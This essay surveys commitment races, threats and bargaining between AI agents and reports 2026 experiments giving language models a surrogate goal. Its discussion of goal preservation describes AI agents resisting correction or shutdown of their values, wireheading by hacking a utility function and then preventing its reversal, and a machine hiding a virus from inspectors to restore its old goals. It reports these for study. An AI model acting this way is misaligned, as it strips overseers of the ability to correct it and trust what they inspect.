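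Suppose conflict is worth nothing to either side, and an AI that has not locked in a demand will accept 40. If q is the probability that the other AI has locked in its demand, locking in is worth 60(1 − q), which is more than 40 when q is below one third. An AI that instead expects to get 20 from a conflict will lock in whenever q is below one half. The Center also counts changes of values as commitments. The two agents who both insisted on $80 had entered the same kind of race by changing their values.

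Agents can end up in conflict even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two machines that modify themselves to punish bullying, then meet years later and go to war because they use different standards of fairness. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

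The two standards can conflict. Suppose the machines must divide 100 units of a resource and the first has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each 50, since that maximises the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first machine about 33 and the second about 67, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If each prefers the standard that favours it, they demand 50 and 67, a total of 117, and each sincerely judges that the other is demanding more than its fair share.

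### Why a promise to back down can be costly

An AI could try to avoid this by demanding 60 percent unless it finds that the other side has made an incompatible demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the other side could exploit that policy by demanding more, knowing that the first AI will back down. Each AI may expect such exploitation and therefore prefer an unconditional demand.

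In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni examines the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who bargain through programs. Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own, but Alice can include a clause that demands more if he has looked, because someone who looks first is probably planning to adapt. Bob could instead choose his program without looking and have it lower his demand if the two demands clash, but Alice can include a clause for that too.

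Suppose Alice would demand 70 if Bob adapts to her demand, leaving him with 30. If Bob blindly locks in a demand for 50, he gets 50 unless Alice has locked in more than 50, in which case they clash and he gets nothing. The blind demand is better for him if the chance of a clash is below 40 percent. DiGiovanni concludes only that the ability to make conditional commitments does not rule out clashes, not that clashes are inevitable or rational.

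Renegotiation programs can avoid this kind of exploitation by withdrawing their offer from anyone who demands more because of it.

### Whether updateless agents escape the race

An updateless agent can wait until a dispute arises and then do what it would have wanted to commit to, so it seems to have no need to rush into commitments. Kokotajlo is less reassured, and compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent that becomes updateless early may be relying on beliefs it has hardly examined.

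DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that updatelessness can prevent careless commitments, such as a demand by an agent that hadn't thought of another fair way to divide the resource. But an updateless agent still has a reason not to let its demand depend on the other agent's. If both agents reason this way, they are back in a game of Chicken, each choosing without seeing the other's choice.

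In the earlier version of Chicken, daring was worth 5 − 14q and swerving 3 − 2q, where q was the chance that the other driver would dare. If two updateless drivers each start out believing that q is 10 percent, each expects 3.6 from daring and 2.8 from swerving. Both dare, because that policy is best by their prior beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong and each gets −9.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that an agent never has to avoid information, since it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wished. That is true, but the earlier self must still choose a response to a driver who is going to dare. A policy of swerving avoids the crash but encourages the other driver to dare.

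The drivers might avoid crashing if they knew they reasoned identically, because they would then be choosing between both daring, for −9 each, and both swerving, for 3 each. DiGiovanni doubts that even very capable agents would be so alike. Two agents can share a decision theory but model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

### Never giving in to threats

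An agent might adopt a policy of refusing every threat, so that nobody gains by making one. Suppose the agent loses 5 if it concedes and 20 if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. If it always concedes and always faces threats, it loses 5. If it always refuses, it loses 20z on average, where z is the chance of facing a threat anyway. Refusing is better if z is below one quarter.

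Someone who committed to a threat before learning of the victim's policy, or who expected a different policy, can still threaten the victim. By the time they meet, the threatener's mistake does as much harm to the victim as to the threatener. An aversion to giving in that was strong enough to make the victim always refuse would bring the same losses.

A milder policy is to reject unfair offers only some of the time. If someone proposes to keep $60 of $100, the responder can accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $50 it would get from an equal split, and the responder averages about $33 instead of nothing. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* objects that this works only if nearly everyone adopts the same policy, or if the other side adjusts its demands to it. The responder didn't choose its policy in response to the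 proposer's, so it can't be confident that the proposer will be more flexible.

The LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents face less time pressure than Kokotajlo thinks. An agent only has to commit before it examines the other side's commitment, and it can think for as long as it likes until then. To keep mistakes from becoming disasters, the post proposes graded punishment. In its example, two sides each claim 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, plus half a percentage point more for every point its own share falls below 51, so each ends up with 47 percent.

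Under the same rule, two claims of 60 percent would leave each side with 20 percent, and two claims of two thirds would leave them with nothing. Without the extra punishment, an agent that claimed 70 percent would lose nothing by overreaching, because it would get 70 percent from a timid opponent and keep 49 percent after a clash with a firm one.

Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might make an exception to its policy by giving in to any opponent that bound itself before it could have known about the exception. This seems to avoid a fight without encouraging opponents to bind themselves, because the exception doesn't cover those that did so to benefit from it. But if agents commonly make this exception, opponents that bind themselves blindly win, and the race to commit returns.

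A commenter on the post argued that refusing punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, even if the opponent can no longer respond. If people who want unfair terms often turn themselves into "rocks", others will come to suspect every rock and refuse it. The post's author thought this might be the better account, but was less sure that it would lead to fair outcomes. Refusal can deter such a decision only if whoever makes it has some idea of how others will respond, so it cannot deter an opponent that commits without considering them at all.

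### Policies that can change when new possibilities come to mind

An early commitment may leave out possibilities that the agent has never imagined. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish two responses to discovering such a possibility. A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior probability it should have assigned to the new possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best with that prior.

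A driver playing Chicken against a predictor that moves first illustrates the difference. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that the driver will dare regardless, and the driver then gets 0. If the predictor dares, the driver gets −1 by swerving and −10 by daring. The driver plans to always dare. The predictor then dares, and the driver realises for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and dare whatever the driver's policy is.

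The driver may decide that it should have put the chance of a crazy predictor at c. On that estimate, always daring had an expected payoff of −10c, and swerving when the predictor dares had an expected payoff of −1. An open-minded driver therefore swerves if c is above one tenth. At c = 0.2, changing the policy improves its expected payoff from −2 to −1. A driver that had acquired a strong enough taste for daring would still dare, because learning about crazy predictors doesn't change what it enjoys.

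But a normal predictor can foresee this change, so it dares in order to make the driver think of crazy predictors, and wins. Macé and colleagues also define a version that revises its policy only when doing so doesn't expose it to such exploitation. In this game that version always dares, so its expected payoff is −2 under the driver's revised beliefs. They prefer the version that gets −1, even though a normal predictor can exploit it. An agent may therefore have to accept some exploitation to get the policy that is best in advance.

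### Misjudging the opponents

The same trade-off arises in the attack game. Suppose the defender committed to retaliation because it thought the chance of an unpreventable attack was 10 percent. Before any attack comes, it receives a warning that the chance is actually 50 percent, a possibility it had not considered. The warning may be true, or an attacker may have faked it to make the defender drop its threat. The table gives the defender's expected payoffs, measured by its original values.

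| Defender | The warning is true | An attacker faked it |
|---|---|---|
| Device that always retaliates | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Taste for retaliation worth 6 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Closed-minded updateless agent | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Agent that drops the threat on any such warning | 6 | 6 |

An open-minded defender loses 3.1 if it believes a false warning but only 0.5 if it ignores a true one, so it should drop its threat only if it is more than about 86 percent sure that the warning is true. If retaliation would leave it with −20 instead of 1, it would lose 11 by ignoring a true warning and only 1 by believing a false one, so it should drop the threat if the chance that the warning is true is above about 8 percent.

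When the warning is true, the defender with the device can see that it would be better off without the device, while the defender with the taste still approves of having changed its preferences. Neither can be fooled into dropping its threat. A defender willing to revise its policy gives attackers a reason to issue false warnings, so it needs evidence they can't easily fake, such as a record of attacks on others who were known to retaliate.

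## Whether the change can be undone and what happens to the original values

A defender may learn that the danger of an unpreventable attack is actually 50 percent a year, which makes its commitment a mistake. By its original values, standing ready to retaliate is then worth 5.5 a year, and yielding is worth 6. If a device binds the defender, it would give up as much as 0.5 a year to get rid of the device. If the defender instead has a taste for retaliation worth 6, it would want to keep the taste. By its new values, it expects 8.5 a year with the taste and 6 without it, so it would give up as much as 2.5 a year to avoid being changed back.

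A distaste of 6 for yielding is even harder to reverse. The defender now values yielding at nothing, so it would give up as much as 5.5 a year to keep this distaste. Yet this change interfered least with the defender's other choices, such as whether to buy an alarm.

### Why agents protect the values they have

Omohundro's argument that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions explains the refusal. An agent judges a proposed change by its current goals, which it is more likely to achieve if its future self shares them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but that agents with different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists goal preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources among these intermediate goals.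 It allows an exception for an agent that makes itself easier to deal with by changing its goals so that it always honours contracts.

The argument applies to whatever goals an agent currently has, even if it acquired them recently. An agent that protected its original values before a change will therefore protect its new values afterwards.

Everitt and colleagues describe the drawbacks of this stability for their "realistic" agent, which judges every change by its present utility function. If its designers gave it the wrong function, it will resist correction. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what they wanted, it will prefer to stop learning. A defender with a new taste likewise resists its earlier self's wishes when they conflict with that taste.

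An agent that judges the future by whatever values it will have then is no easier to restore to its original values. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum whatever happens. After that, it only needs to make sure nobody changes the function back.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that an agent must preserve its goals to be rational in pursuing them. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing those ends for good reasons). The usual argument for goal preservation relies on means-rationality. But an agent that abandons a goal, they argue, never fails to take the required means to a goal it has, because any such failure comes after it has given up the goal.

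A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper adapted one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic says that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting a necessary means to one. In the critic's view, it doesn't matter that she will have stopped caring by the time the wall is left unfinished.

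Another commenter thought that developers would probably build AI systems that judge the future by their present values, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does, which would give those systems a reason to keep their values. Southan found this plausible but replied that an AI system might have other reasons to preserve its goals, and that the paper claims only that abandoning a goal is not a failure of means-rationality.

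An agent that changes its preferences to do better by its original values must also judge the future by the values it has when it decides, because the benefits come after the change. The critic's point about Marian therefore seems right for the agents considered here. If it were wrong, preference change would be less useful for deterrence, because a defender could drop its preference for retaliating after an attack without being irrational, and attackers would know this.

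### An exit that closes in time

A bound defender will look for a way out once keeping its commitment would harm it. If it can get out after an attack, it always will, so attackers who know about the exit won't fear the device. A hidden exit is a kind of bluff, and when the chance of an unpreventable attack is 10 percent, it is worth having only if attackers would discover it less than about 14 percent of the time.

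A publicly known way to undo the change weakens deterrence less if it becomes unavailable as soon as an attack begins. The attacker still faces certain retaliation, but a defender that learns in peacetime that the danger is 50 percent can switch off the device and get 6 a year instead of 5.5. Similarly, someone who makes a promise can keep the right to withdraw it until the other side has begun to rely on it. However, the option to withdraw gives opponents a reason to pressure or trick the agent into withdrawing early. Requiring a year's notice would make a sudden threat or a false warning less effective, though the defender would also have to wait a year to switch off the device after a true warning.

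A defender that values retaliation for its own sake would not use an option to undo the change, because it does not want its original values back. Restoring them requires a mechanism that works without its consent.

### Switching back in secret

Miller and colleagues consider a machine that changes its utility function to win others' trust and hides a computer virus near its code to restore the old function later. In the meantime, the machine really has the new values, so an inspector who looked only at its current utility function would find nothing wrong. The machine won't want to switch back when the time comes, so the virus will have to act against its wishes.

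The changed machine can anticipate this. In the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, the paperclip machine eventually becomes powerful enough to impose its will on humanity, which it has come to care about. It remembers having been too unsophisticated to plant a virus, but its past self might have falsified that memory. It uses considerable computing power to search for one and briefly considers destroying itself, but decides that the risk is too small to justify doing so.

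By the machine's original values, the search is wasteful even if it succeeds, because it uses up resources and removes the one thing that would have restored those values. Miller and colleagues conclude that the expected loss from such precautions reduces the benefit of changing. In the attack game, a taste for retaliation is worth 3.1 a year by the original values when the chance of an unpreventable attack is 10 percent. If guarding against a virus reduced the payoff by more than that, the change would not be worth making.

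Others will also suspect a virus, which makes the new values less credible. If attackers think the taste will probably be gone by the time they attack, they will attack.

A bound defender could also have a hidden off switch, but it would be glad to find one, so outsiders must do all the searching. A machine with changed values, by contrast, has its own reason to look for anything that might reverse the change.

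### Two good steps to a bad place

A series of changes can ruin an agent's original goal even if each one looks good at the time. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance. To trust each other, they both change their utility functions to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally, expecting more of both.

They then meet a third, powerful machine that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its values. The figures below are one way to fill in the story.

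| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the original paperclip goal | Value by the shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Alliance | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| War with the third machine | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Giving in to the third machine | 0 | 90 | 0 | 45 |

The paperclip maximiser joins the alliance because 50 is more than 30. When the third machine arrives, the former paperclip maximiser judges by the shared goal and gives in, because 45 is more than 20. By its original goal, it should have fought for the 20 paperclips. It now wants no paperclips to exist and will oppose any attempt to restore its original goal.

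Miller and colleagues suggest that when the machine first changes its utility function, it should also give itself an enormous penalty for any later change that would make it worse off as judged by the original function. It would then refuse the third machine's demand. If it did the same with every change, it would refuse any new utility function that made it worse off as judged by any of the earlier ones.

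This protection makes the machine a less attractive ally. In the example, the thumbtack maximiser would get 90 thumbtacks if both machines gave in but only 20 from a war, so its partner's safeguard could leave it with 70 fewer. Miller and colleagues have a more general concern about trust. The machine might use its first change to make later changes easier whenever they would help its original goal, but a thumbtack maximiser has little reason to trust a partner that could easily lose its fondness for thumbtacks in the next change.

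The safeguard also doesn't stop a machine from gradually giving up its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine an environment in which many machines compete for scarce resources and any that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies. Each machine can gain an advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a more reliable partner or a more frightening enemy. A dead machine makes no paperclips, so the safeguard allows every concession. If each concession removes a tenth of the remaining weight on paperclips, only 12 percent is left after 20.

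The machines would do better to agree on a limit, such as always giving paperclips at least half the weight. But a machine could cheat by going below the limit in a way that only one neighbour could see. Miller and colleagues think the weight on paperclips would probably never reach zero, because the safeguard would rule out a change that reduced the expected number of paperclips.

### Whether Alice would delete the sphere

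An agent that adopts a surrogate goal may undo the change too readily. Yudkowsky considered a machine with the utility function U = V + W, where V represents what its designers value and W makes the worst possible outcome a pointless event, such as someone writing a particular string of characters on a piece of paper. Extortionists would then threaten to write the string, and an error that reversed the machine's goals would lead it to produce harmless pieces of paper.

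Yudkowsky objected that the machine would notice this terrible event was likely only because it counted as terrible under W. The machine could then prevent the event by leaving W out of its successor's utility function. He considered choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W would not prevent it. W would need a weight small enough that the machine would spend only a little effort on prevention. But he preferred not to give an early system a complete description of human values.

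In Alice's case, the strength of the objection depends on what Bob would do if she stopped caring about platinum spheres. Suppose again that she concedes to 70 percent of threats, losing 5 each time, and that under her new values a sphere and her death are equally bad, at 20 each. If she drops the surrogate goal and Bob can see this, he goes back to threatening her life.

| What Alice does next | What Bob threatens | Expected loss by her new values | Expected loss by her original values |
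|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the surrogate goal | To make the sphere | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Drops it | To kill her | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Replaces it with another harmless goal | To violate the newest goal | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Under her new values, Alice gains nothing by dropping the surrogate goal if Bob would then make death threats as often as he now threatens the surrogate. If he would make them only half as often, because they are riskier for him, dropping it would reduce her expected loss to 4.75 under her new values but raise it from 3.5 to 4.75 under her original ones. A surrogate that is much easier to threaten than the original goal attracts threats more reliably, but it also gives Alice a stronger reason to drop it.

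Replacing the goal is tempting even if the two threats are equally easy. Baumann accepts that Alice may want to replace her goal again, but thinks this problem can be overcome. She could commit to making no further changes, for instance by valuing her new utility function for its own sake. In the example, a dislike of further change worth more than 6 would be enough.

That dislike would also stop her from correcting any mistake that lost her less than 6. Baumann acknowledges a similar problem with making further changes impossible, since there may be good reasons to change that nobody has discovered yet. A dormant goal, which takes effect only when someone makes a threat, seems to avoid part of this problem. Until then Alice has her original values, which give her no reason to remove the trigger.

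Baumann adds that the problem doesn't seem to arise for an updateless agent, which has no additional goal to delete.

### A change that pays and a change that lasts

A change can be a good bet by the original values and still give worse results by those values later. Suppose a defender plans for 30 years. For the first ten, the risk of an unpreventable attack is 10 percent a year, so a taste for retaliation brings 3.1 a year more than yielding would. There is then a 20 percent chance that the risk rises to 90 percent a year for the remaining 20 years, in which case the taste brings 4.1 a year less than yielding would.

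If the danger stays low, the defender gains 93 over the whole period. If it rises, the defender gains 31 and then loses 82, for a net loss of 51. The expected gain is 0.8 × 93 − 0.2 × 51 = 64.2, so adopting a permanent taste is worthwhile. The expected gain would be 80.6 if the defender could lose the taste when the danger rose. But by its new values, the defender would not want to lose the taste, because it would still expect 7.3 a year with it and 6 without it.

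The defender can gain this extra value by making the change temporary. It could arrange for the taste to expire after ten years and then, with its original preferences restored, decide whether to renew it. The expiry must be automatic, like the wearing off of the drug in Parfit's robbery case, because the changed defender would give up as much as 1.3 a year to prevent it if the danger had risen. Unlike a hidden virus, a public expiry date involves no deception. Attackers know that the threat is real until then, although they may wait to attack between expiry and renewal.

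How much of the original values remains in the meantime depends on the type of change. A taste for retaliation adds a term to the defender's utility function, so the defender still values peace and everything else it cared about before, and would go on pursuing those things if all the attackers disappeared. A defender that had replaced its whole utility function with one that rewarded only obedience to the rule "retaliate if attacked" would have nothing left to pursue once the attackers were gone.

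### Merging two sets of values

Agents can also combine their goals so that each one's original values survive in the other. Miller and colleagues call this "conservation of preferences". A paperclip maximiser that gives thumbtacks half the weight in its goals gains a partner that gives paperclips half the weight in its own.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, develops the idea for agents that may never meet but reason so similarly that if one cooperates, the others probably will too. Each would act on a shared "compromise" utility function instead of its own. Oesterheld uses a theorem by John Harsanyi to show what form this function must take. If it never ranks one prospect below another that everyone likes no better, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum:

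u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

Here each u is one agent's utility function and each λ is the weight on that function, which cannot be negative. The theorem does not determine the weights. Oesterheld argues that agents should not give their own utility functions extra weight, because they would then miss some gains from trade. Suppose two agents can each either get x for themselves or give the other slightly more than x. Both do better if both give, but agents that put extra weight on themselves will refuse when the difference is small.

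Scaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1 and weighting them equally can also fail. A millionaire who compromised with a beggar on those terms might spend half their fortune on the beggar's aims and get little in return. Oesterheld therefore proposes weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise, but admits that the right way to measure this gain is unsettled.

The expected gain depends on when the agents choose the weights. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each receive two buttons that control a cake machine. One agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each agent can press only one of its buttons. The first sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20 percent more cake to the other agent. They don't yet know which flavour the machine makes.

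Suppose the smaller amount is one unit, worth 2 to an agent that prefers its flavour and 1 to an agent that prefers the other flavour. If both flavours are equally likely, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Utility if the machine makes the agent's favourite flavour | Utility if it makes the other flavour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sends cake to itself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
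| They choose weights after learning the flavour, so that both gain | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| They fix equal weights before learning the flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Fixing the weights beforehand is best on average because all the cake goes to whichever agent likes it more. But if the machine turns out to make vanilla, the agent that prefers strawberry gets nothing, when it could have had 1 by refusing to merge. Oesterheld concludes that the agents should still commit in advance, despite a considerable chance of a net loss.

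The unlucky agent's attitude depends on how it made the commitment. If it has adopted the merged utility function, it is content, because giving away 1.2 units of vanilla scores 2.4 under that function and keeping one unit scores 1. If it has kept its own values and is following a policy, it sees that it is getting nothing and would like to stop.

### A policy built on a mistaken prior

Keeping the original values does not guarantee that an agent will continue to serve them. Suppose the cake machine always makes the same flavour. For the agent that prefers strawberry, fixing equal weights in advance is better than not merging only if the chance of strawberry is above about 29 percent. The agent commits because it thinks the chance is 50 percent, but a more careful look at the machine would have shown it was 10 percent. The policy was therefore worth 0.44 a day in advance, compared with 1.1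 from not merging.

Once the machine starts making vanilla, the agent gives away its share every day and gets nothing in return. An updateless agent that sticks to its prior will do this forever, even though it still wants cake and knows what it loses by following the policy. Learning the flavour gives it no reason to stop unless it is also willing to revise its view of what its prior should have been.

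A policy can also prevent an agent from finding out that it was wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that maximises expected utility may explore too little to correct a false model of the world. If its designers make it experiment, a realistic agent may remove that habit, because experiments usually lower its expected utility.

Deterrence has the same problem, since a defender that stands ready to retaliate never learns whether attackers would have stayed away anyway. Suppose the chance of an unpreventable attack is 10 percent a year and the defender could test this by openly dropping its threat for a year. If other attackers then came, the defender would lose 3.1. If they stayed away, it could do without the threat and gain 0.5 a year, or 10 over 20 years.

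By its original values, the defender should run this test if it thinks there is more than about a 24 percent chance that attackers would stay away. A defender with a device it can switch off in peacetime would be willing to run the test. A defender with a taste for retaliation worth 6 would not, because even if attackers stayed away, it would expect 9.6 a year by its new values, less than the 9.7 it gets now.

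## Experiments on giving language models a surrogate goal

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believed were the first experiments on giving language models a surrogate goal. The models advised the target of a threat on whether to give in, and their surrogate goal was to stop threateners from burning their own money. Each model was supposed to recommend giving in to a threat to burn $10,000 exactly as often as to a threat to spend $10,000 on hurting the person it advised.

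Teaching a model to respond to surrogate threats as it does to ordinary ones is harder than teaching it one correct answer, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If it gives in to an ordinary threat a quarter of the time, it should also give in to the matching surrogate threat a quarter of the time. Another model might give in to the same ordinary threat half the time and so need a different target. It is therefore difficult to write one set of example answers that suits every model.

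### Four methods

The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt and instruct the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 as identical to the threatener spending $1,000 on harming the user. The prompt also included examples of what counted as a surrogate threat and an instruction to ignore the goal in every other situation.

The second method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. Oesterheld and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on surrogate threats paired with responses that a model had given to the corresponding ordinary threats. The responses came from either GPT-3.5 itself or the stronger GPT-4. They discarded some of GPT-4's responses so that the proportion that gave in matched GPT-3.5's usual rate. They also trained the model to keep its usual responses to ordinary threats and to refuse pointless ones.

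The third method divided the task into three steps, each with a separate prompt:

1. The model decides whether a text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the text, replacing that threat with an ordinary one that would cost the threatener the same amount.
3. The model responds to the rewritten text, or to the original if it found no surrogate threat.

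In the third step, the model sees nothing about surrogate goals or the threat to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model would be less willing to give in if it knew the threat was harmless to the user. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model must respond to the surrogate threat as it would to the ordinary one.

The fourth method used the same three steps, but with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

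### The scenarios

GPT-4 drafted 101 threat scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to pay for a campaign of damaging rumours in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of money in the surrogate version.

Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, in which the threatener would waste money on something neither side cared about, such as baking pineapple pizzas. A model with the right surrogate goal should ignore such threats. But in early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Some other models never gave in to any threat, which made matching their responses trivial.

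Oesterheld and colleagues therefore gave all the models detailed advice on which threats to take seriously. One example of a threat to ignore was an agent threatening to waste its resources on useless actions, which nearly describes the surrogate threat, so the simple surrogate prompt had to override this advice. The three-step method avoided the conflict because its last step dealt only with the translated threat. This may explain part of the difference between the two methods' results.

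Another 1,216 scenarios involved burning money but no threats. In 950 of them the money might burn by accident, and in 266 someone planned to burn it, often as performance art. These scenarios tested whether a model had started to protect banknotes in general. Some were deliberately confusing. In one, for example, a bush fire was "threatening" a house full of cash.

### Measuring the match

For each scenario, let p₀ be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat, and p₁ the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The main measure is the average of

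(p₁ − p₀)²

over all the scenarios. A perfect match scores 0. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

Oesterheld and colleagues could not observe these probabilities directly, so they estimated them from 20 responses per scenario. Chance alone makes two such samples differ. If both true probabilities were 70 percent, the squared difference between the samples would average 0.021, which looks like a real gap of about 14 points. They corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of the sampling error:

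(x̄ − ȳ)² − x̄(1 − x̄)/19 − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/19,

where x̄ and ȳ are the proportions of the two samples that gave in. With 14 and 12 concessions out of 20, the result is 0.01 − 0.011 − 0.013, or about −0.014. A negative estimate does not mean that the match is better than perfect, only that the samples differ by less than chance would usually produce. With 14 and 6 concessions, the estimate is 0.138, which points to a real difference.

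### Results

Fine-tuning matched the target best, and the three-step method was a close second, with or without the fine-tuned translator. The simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same for all the models tested.

| Method | Match on surrogate threats | Effect on ordinary threats | Typical shift when money may burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Large | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, more than 10 without |
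| Fine-tuning | Best | None detectable | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | None detectable | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The figures in the last column are square roots of average squared changes, so a shift of 9 points in every scenario would produce the same figure as a shift of 90 points in one scenario out of a hundred. The single large shift would be more worrying if that scenario were important. The fine-tuned models in this comparison also used the simple prompt, which may have caused some of their 9-point shift.

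Fine-tuning and the three-step method generally didn't make models more likely to give in to pointless threats, but the simple prompt had inconsistent effects. Fine-tuning also worked better with GPT-3.5's own responses than with GPT-4's, so the better results didn't come from copying a more capable model.

Tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming showed little or no harm from fine-tuning or the three-step method. The simple prompt made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus do much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions, but the prompt did not affect GPT-4's scores. On a test of truthfulness, only the simple prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models. The methods had at most a small effect on which statements about goals and personality the models agreed with, although the simple prompt made GPT-4 refuse to answer far more often. The comparison of agreement used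 only the 197 of 2,200 statements to which every combination of model and method gave a valid answer.

Overall, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it has the fewest side effects. When the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original question as if nobody had added a surrogate goal. But the method depends on every step working. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that it produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

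### How far the methods resemble the two routes

Oesterheld and colleagues compared engineering techniques, but one can also read their results as a rough comparison of preference change and policy commitment. Fine-tuning alters the model's own dispositions, as an added goal would alter Alice's. The three-step method leaves the model unchanged and adds an external rule, much as the concession-equivalent policy would do for Alice. On this reading, the two routes produce nearly the same responses to threats, but the altered disposition affects behavior in other situations more.

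The experiments are a weak parallel to preference change. Someone who cared about preventing money from being burned would try to save banknotes from an accidental fire, but Oesterheld and colleagues wanted their models not to do this. Whichever method they used, they wanted the models to behave like an agent with a dormant goal or a policy. The fine-tuned model may have learned only a pattern of responses. In two of the three main versions of the training data, the responses never mentioned surrogate goals, and the model's later behaviour cannot show whether it has the goal of preventing money from being burned.

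The three-step method is also an odd kind of policy commitment, because the model in the third step believes the threat is real. It therefore avoids the problem raised by critics of resolute choice, who doubt that a rational agent could follow Alice's policy while knowing that the sphere is harmless. Kavka's billionaire ruled out a similar trick by forbidding people to arrange to forget the relevant facts. The method shows how to build a system that follows the policy, but not that an agent could follow it while knowing all the relevant facts.

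Neither model chose to change. Their developers made the changes and could reverse them by removing the extra steps or going back to the earlier model. The experiments did not test whether a fine-tuned model would resist being changed back, as a defender who had come to want retaliation would.

### The missing threatener

A surrogate goal is useful only if threateners believe the agent has it and target it instead of the agent's original goals. The study didn't test this, because GPT-4 wrote the surrogate threats in the scenarios and nobody had to decide which threat to make. An agent could respond to surrogate threats almost exactly as it does to ordinary ones and still fail to protect anyone if threateners don't switch.

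The direction of a small mismatch also matters. In the earlier example, Bob gains 5 if Alice concedes and loses 2 if he carries out a threat. Alice concedes to 70 percent of threats against her life, so Bob expects to gain 2.9 from making one. The table shows what happens if her agent concedes 3 percentage points more or less often than that when Bob threatens the sphere.

| Concessions to threats about the sphere | Bob's expected gain from threatening it | What Bob threatens | Alice's expected loss |
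|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2.69 | Her life | 9.5 |
| 73% | 3.11 | The sphere | 3.65 |

These two errors are equally bad under the squared measure, but the first removes all of Alice's protection, while the second leaves her only 0.15 worse off than a perfect match would. A developer who cannot match the rate exactly should therefore make the agent slightly too willing to concede to surrogate threats.

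Real disputes would also be harder to translate. In David's scenario, the background information mentions the rumours and what they would cost, which gives the translator a strong hint about which ordinary threat to substitute. The models could only give in or refuse, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a real target might respond to negative advertisements by running positive ones, and that it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. An ordinary threat might also draw in a third party that has no interest in the surrogate. They suggest that future studies measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

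The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Oesterheld and colleagues did their fine-tuning in April 2024. Newer models might detect and translate threats more reliably. They might also detect more quickly that a surrogate threat is harmless, which would make it more important to keep the steps separate.

### Testing whether models can reason about SPIs

In the experiments, people designed the scheme and asked models to follow it. In future, AI systems may have to decide for themselves whether to use a surrogate goal or another safe Pareto improvement (SPI). The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in April 2026 that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given substantial background material. This was an impression from working with the models rather than a test result.

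The Center's main concern is that a model, or the people using it, will make an early commitment that rules out an SPI later. It plans to test both how models behave and how they reason. For example, the tests would check whether a model recommends an irreversible demand without considering alternatives, or fails to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help. They would also check whether it misjudges if a proposal is an SPI, or is overconfident about a question that experts still dispute. The Center plans to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents.

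Refusing an SPI can be reasonable. For example, a model might decline because its opponent might respond by bargaining harder, which is the problem Kovarik raised. In scoring these tests, the Center therefore wants to count only clear mistakes, such as a refusal based on a confused account of the other side's incentives. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, proposes a workflow for the tests and a rough standard for which failures are unambiguous.

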